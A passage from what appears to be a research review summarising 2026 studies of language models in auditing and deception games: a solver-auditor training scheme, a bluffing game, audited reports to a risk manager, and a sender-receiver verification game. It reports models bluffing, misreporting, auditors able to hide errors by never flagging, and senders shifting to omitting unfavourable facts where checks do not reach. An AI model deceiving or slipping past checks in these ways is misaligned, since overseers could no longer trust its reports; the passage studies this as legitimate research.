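The comparison therefore does not show how much of the improvement came from changing the rewards. Some of the controller's other reward sets gave a larger reward for abstaining or penalised uncaught errors, and Agarwal and colleagues did not train a solver and auditor with any of those sets held fixed. By the end, the controller's value estimates for all eight sets were between 0.26 and 0.28. Each method had only one training run, so some of the difference could be due to chance.

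Much of the improvement came from abstaining more often, but the solver was good at choosing which problems to skip. When the researchers forced it to answer everything, it failed on 86% of the problems it would have skipped, compared with 58% of all problems. A solver trained alone with a small reward for abstaining did much worse, skipping 97.5% of problems.

The adaptively trained solver was also cautious on LiveCodeBench, a separate benchmark of programming-contest problems. It attempted and failed 56.75% of 400 problems, compared with 84% for the solver trained with fixed 0-or-1 rewards. But it also solved fewer problems than that solver, and it abstained so often that it scored lower under the researchers' own values than the original, untrained model.

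The solver's training seems to have mattered more than the auditor's. When the researchers paired solvers and auditors from different stages of training, the average score rose almost steadily with more solver training but peaked early in the auditor's training. The best pair combined the final solver with an auditor from about a quarter of the way through training.

For work without reliable tests, Agarwal and colleagues suggest sending a judge every flagged answer and a hidden random sample of the others. An auditor could then no longer hide the solver's errors by never raising a flag. They have not tested this.

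### Ready-made models on both sides

*Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (Pechon-Elkins and Chun, 2026) directly tests equilibrium play between language models with a bluffing game. Each player received a secret number from 1 to 6, claimed that number or a higher one, and decided how high an opponent's claim had to be before it would challenge. The higher claim earned 3 points. A player that challenged a bluff gained 4 points and the bluffer lost 4, while a player that challenged an honest claim lost 2.

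In the calculated equilibrium, a third of the claims that players might challenge are bluffs. Challenging then breaks even on average, because catching a bluff gains 4 and challenging a true claim loses 2 (1/3 × 4 = 2/3 × 2). As in the inspection game, the checker's payoffs determine how often the other side cheats.

Players with a number of 3 or lower should bluff two-thirds of the time in this equilibrium. The language models' actual rates ranged from 11% to 73%. A single fixed bluffing rate for each language model predicted its later choices at least as well as any of the equilibrium models tested.

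The wording of the rules could matter more than the payoffs. GPT-4o-mini bluffed 8% of the time under one description of the rules and about 65% under two plainer ones, while Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed close to 59% under all three. An operator who wants to know how often a model will cheat therefore has to measure it under the prompt it will use.

Recording errors can also distort such measurements. A limit on response length caused some models to return empty answers, which the software recorded as honest moves. These and similar substitutions made up 30% of the moves in the bluffing game. The first version of the paper reported that the models converged on the equilibrium, but Pechon-Elkins and Chun later traced much of that result to the substituted moves.

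*Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) held the inspector's behaviour fixed instead. Language-model agents reported to a risk manager with an audit intensity of 0.3, and the audits substantially limited misreporting even when the rewards favoured deception. Checking more claims in each audit made audits fail more often, because a single inconsistent claim caused a failure. An operator who compares failure rates should therefore account for the number of claims checked per audit, since a higher rate may not mean more misreporting.

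*Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) presents a game in which a receiver decides how much to spend on checking a sender's claims. The sender describes something with 12 or 24 attributes, such as a used car or an insurance claim, and may exaggerate, invent or omit facts. The receiver can pay to check some of the claims and then estimates all the attributes. The sender is penalized if a reliable check contradicts its claim. Five models played both roles, with 90 games for each pairing.

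GPT-4.1-mini was the weakest receiver because it checked too much. In the 12-attribute version, its estimates scored 0.83 for accuracy, similar to the other models' 0.83–0.86. But it spent 1.03 on checks, compared with 0.28–0.46 for the others, so its average payoff was −0.20, while theirs ranged from 0.36 to 0.56.

Senders also shifted towards ways of misleading the receiver that the checks did not cover. When Mahmud and colleagues removed all checks, a sender running Grok 4.1 Fast invented and exaggerated far more. When the receiver automatically saw the truth about every attribute the sender mentioned, the sender mostly stopped inventing facts and instead left out unfavourable ones.

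With 24 attributes, no pair of models was stable. Gemini 3 Flash was the best receiver against Grok, but Kimi K2 Thinking was the best sender against Gemini. GPT-5-mini was the best receiver against Kimi, and Grok was the best sender against GPT-5-mini. Operators who kept switching to the best model for the current opponent would therefore keep cycling through the same pairs. The cycle comes from choosing among models, since the experiment did not train them against one another.

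Mahmud and colleagues also tried to reduce Grok's excessive checking as a receiver. They told it how often the most successful receivers had checked the sender's claims, and suggested a spending limit 25% above those receivers' average. In the 24-attribute version, spending on checks fell by 18.7% and Grok's payoff rose by 6.5%, with no loss of accuracy. With 12 attributes, the improvement was only 0.8%. However, the test reused the senders' original messages, so senders could not respond to the reduced checking by making up more claims.
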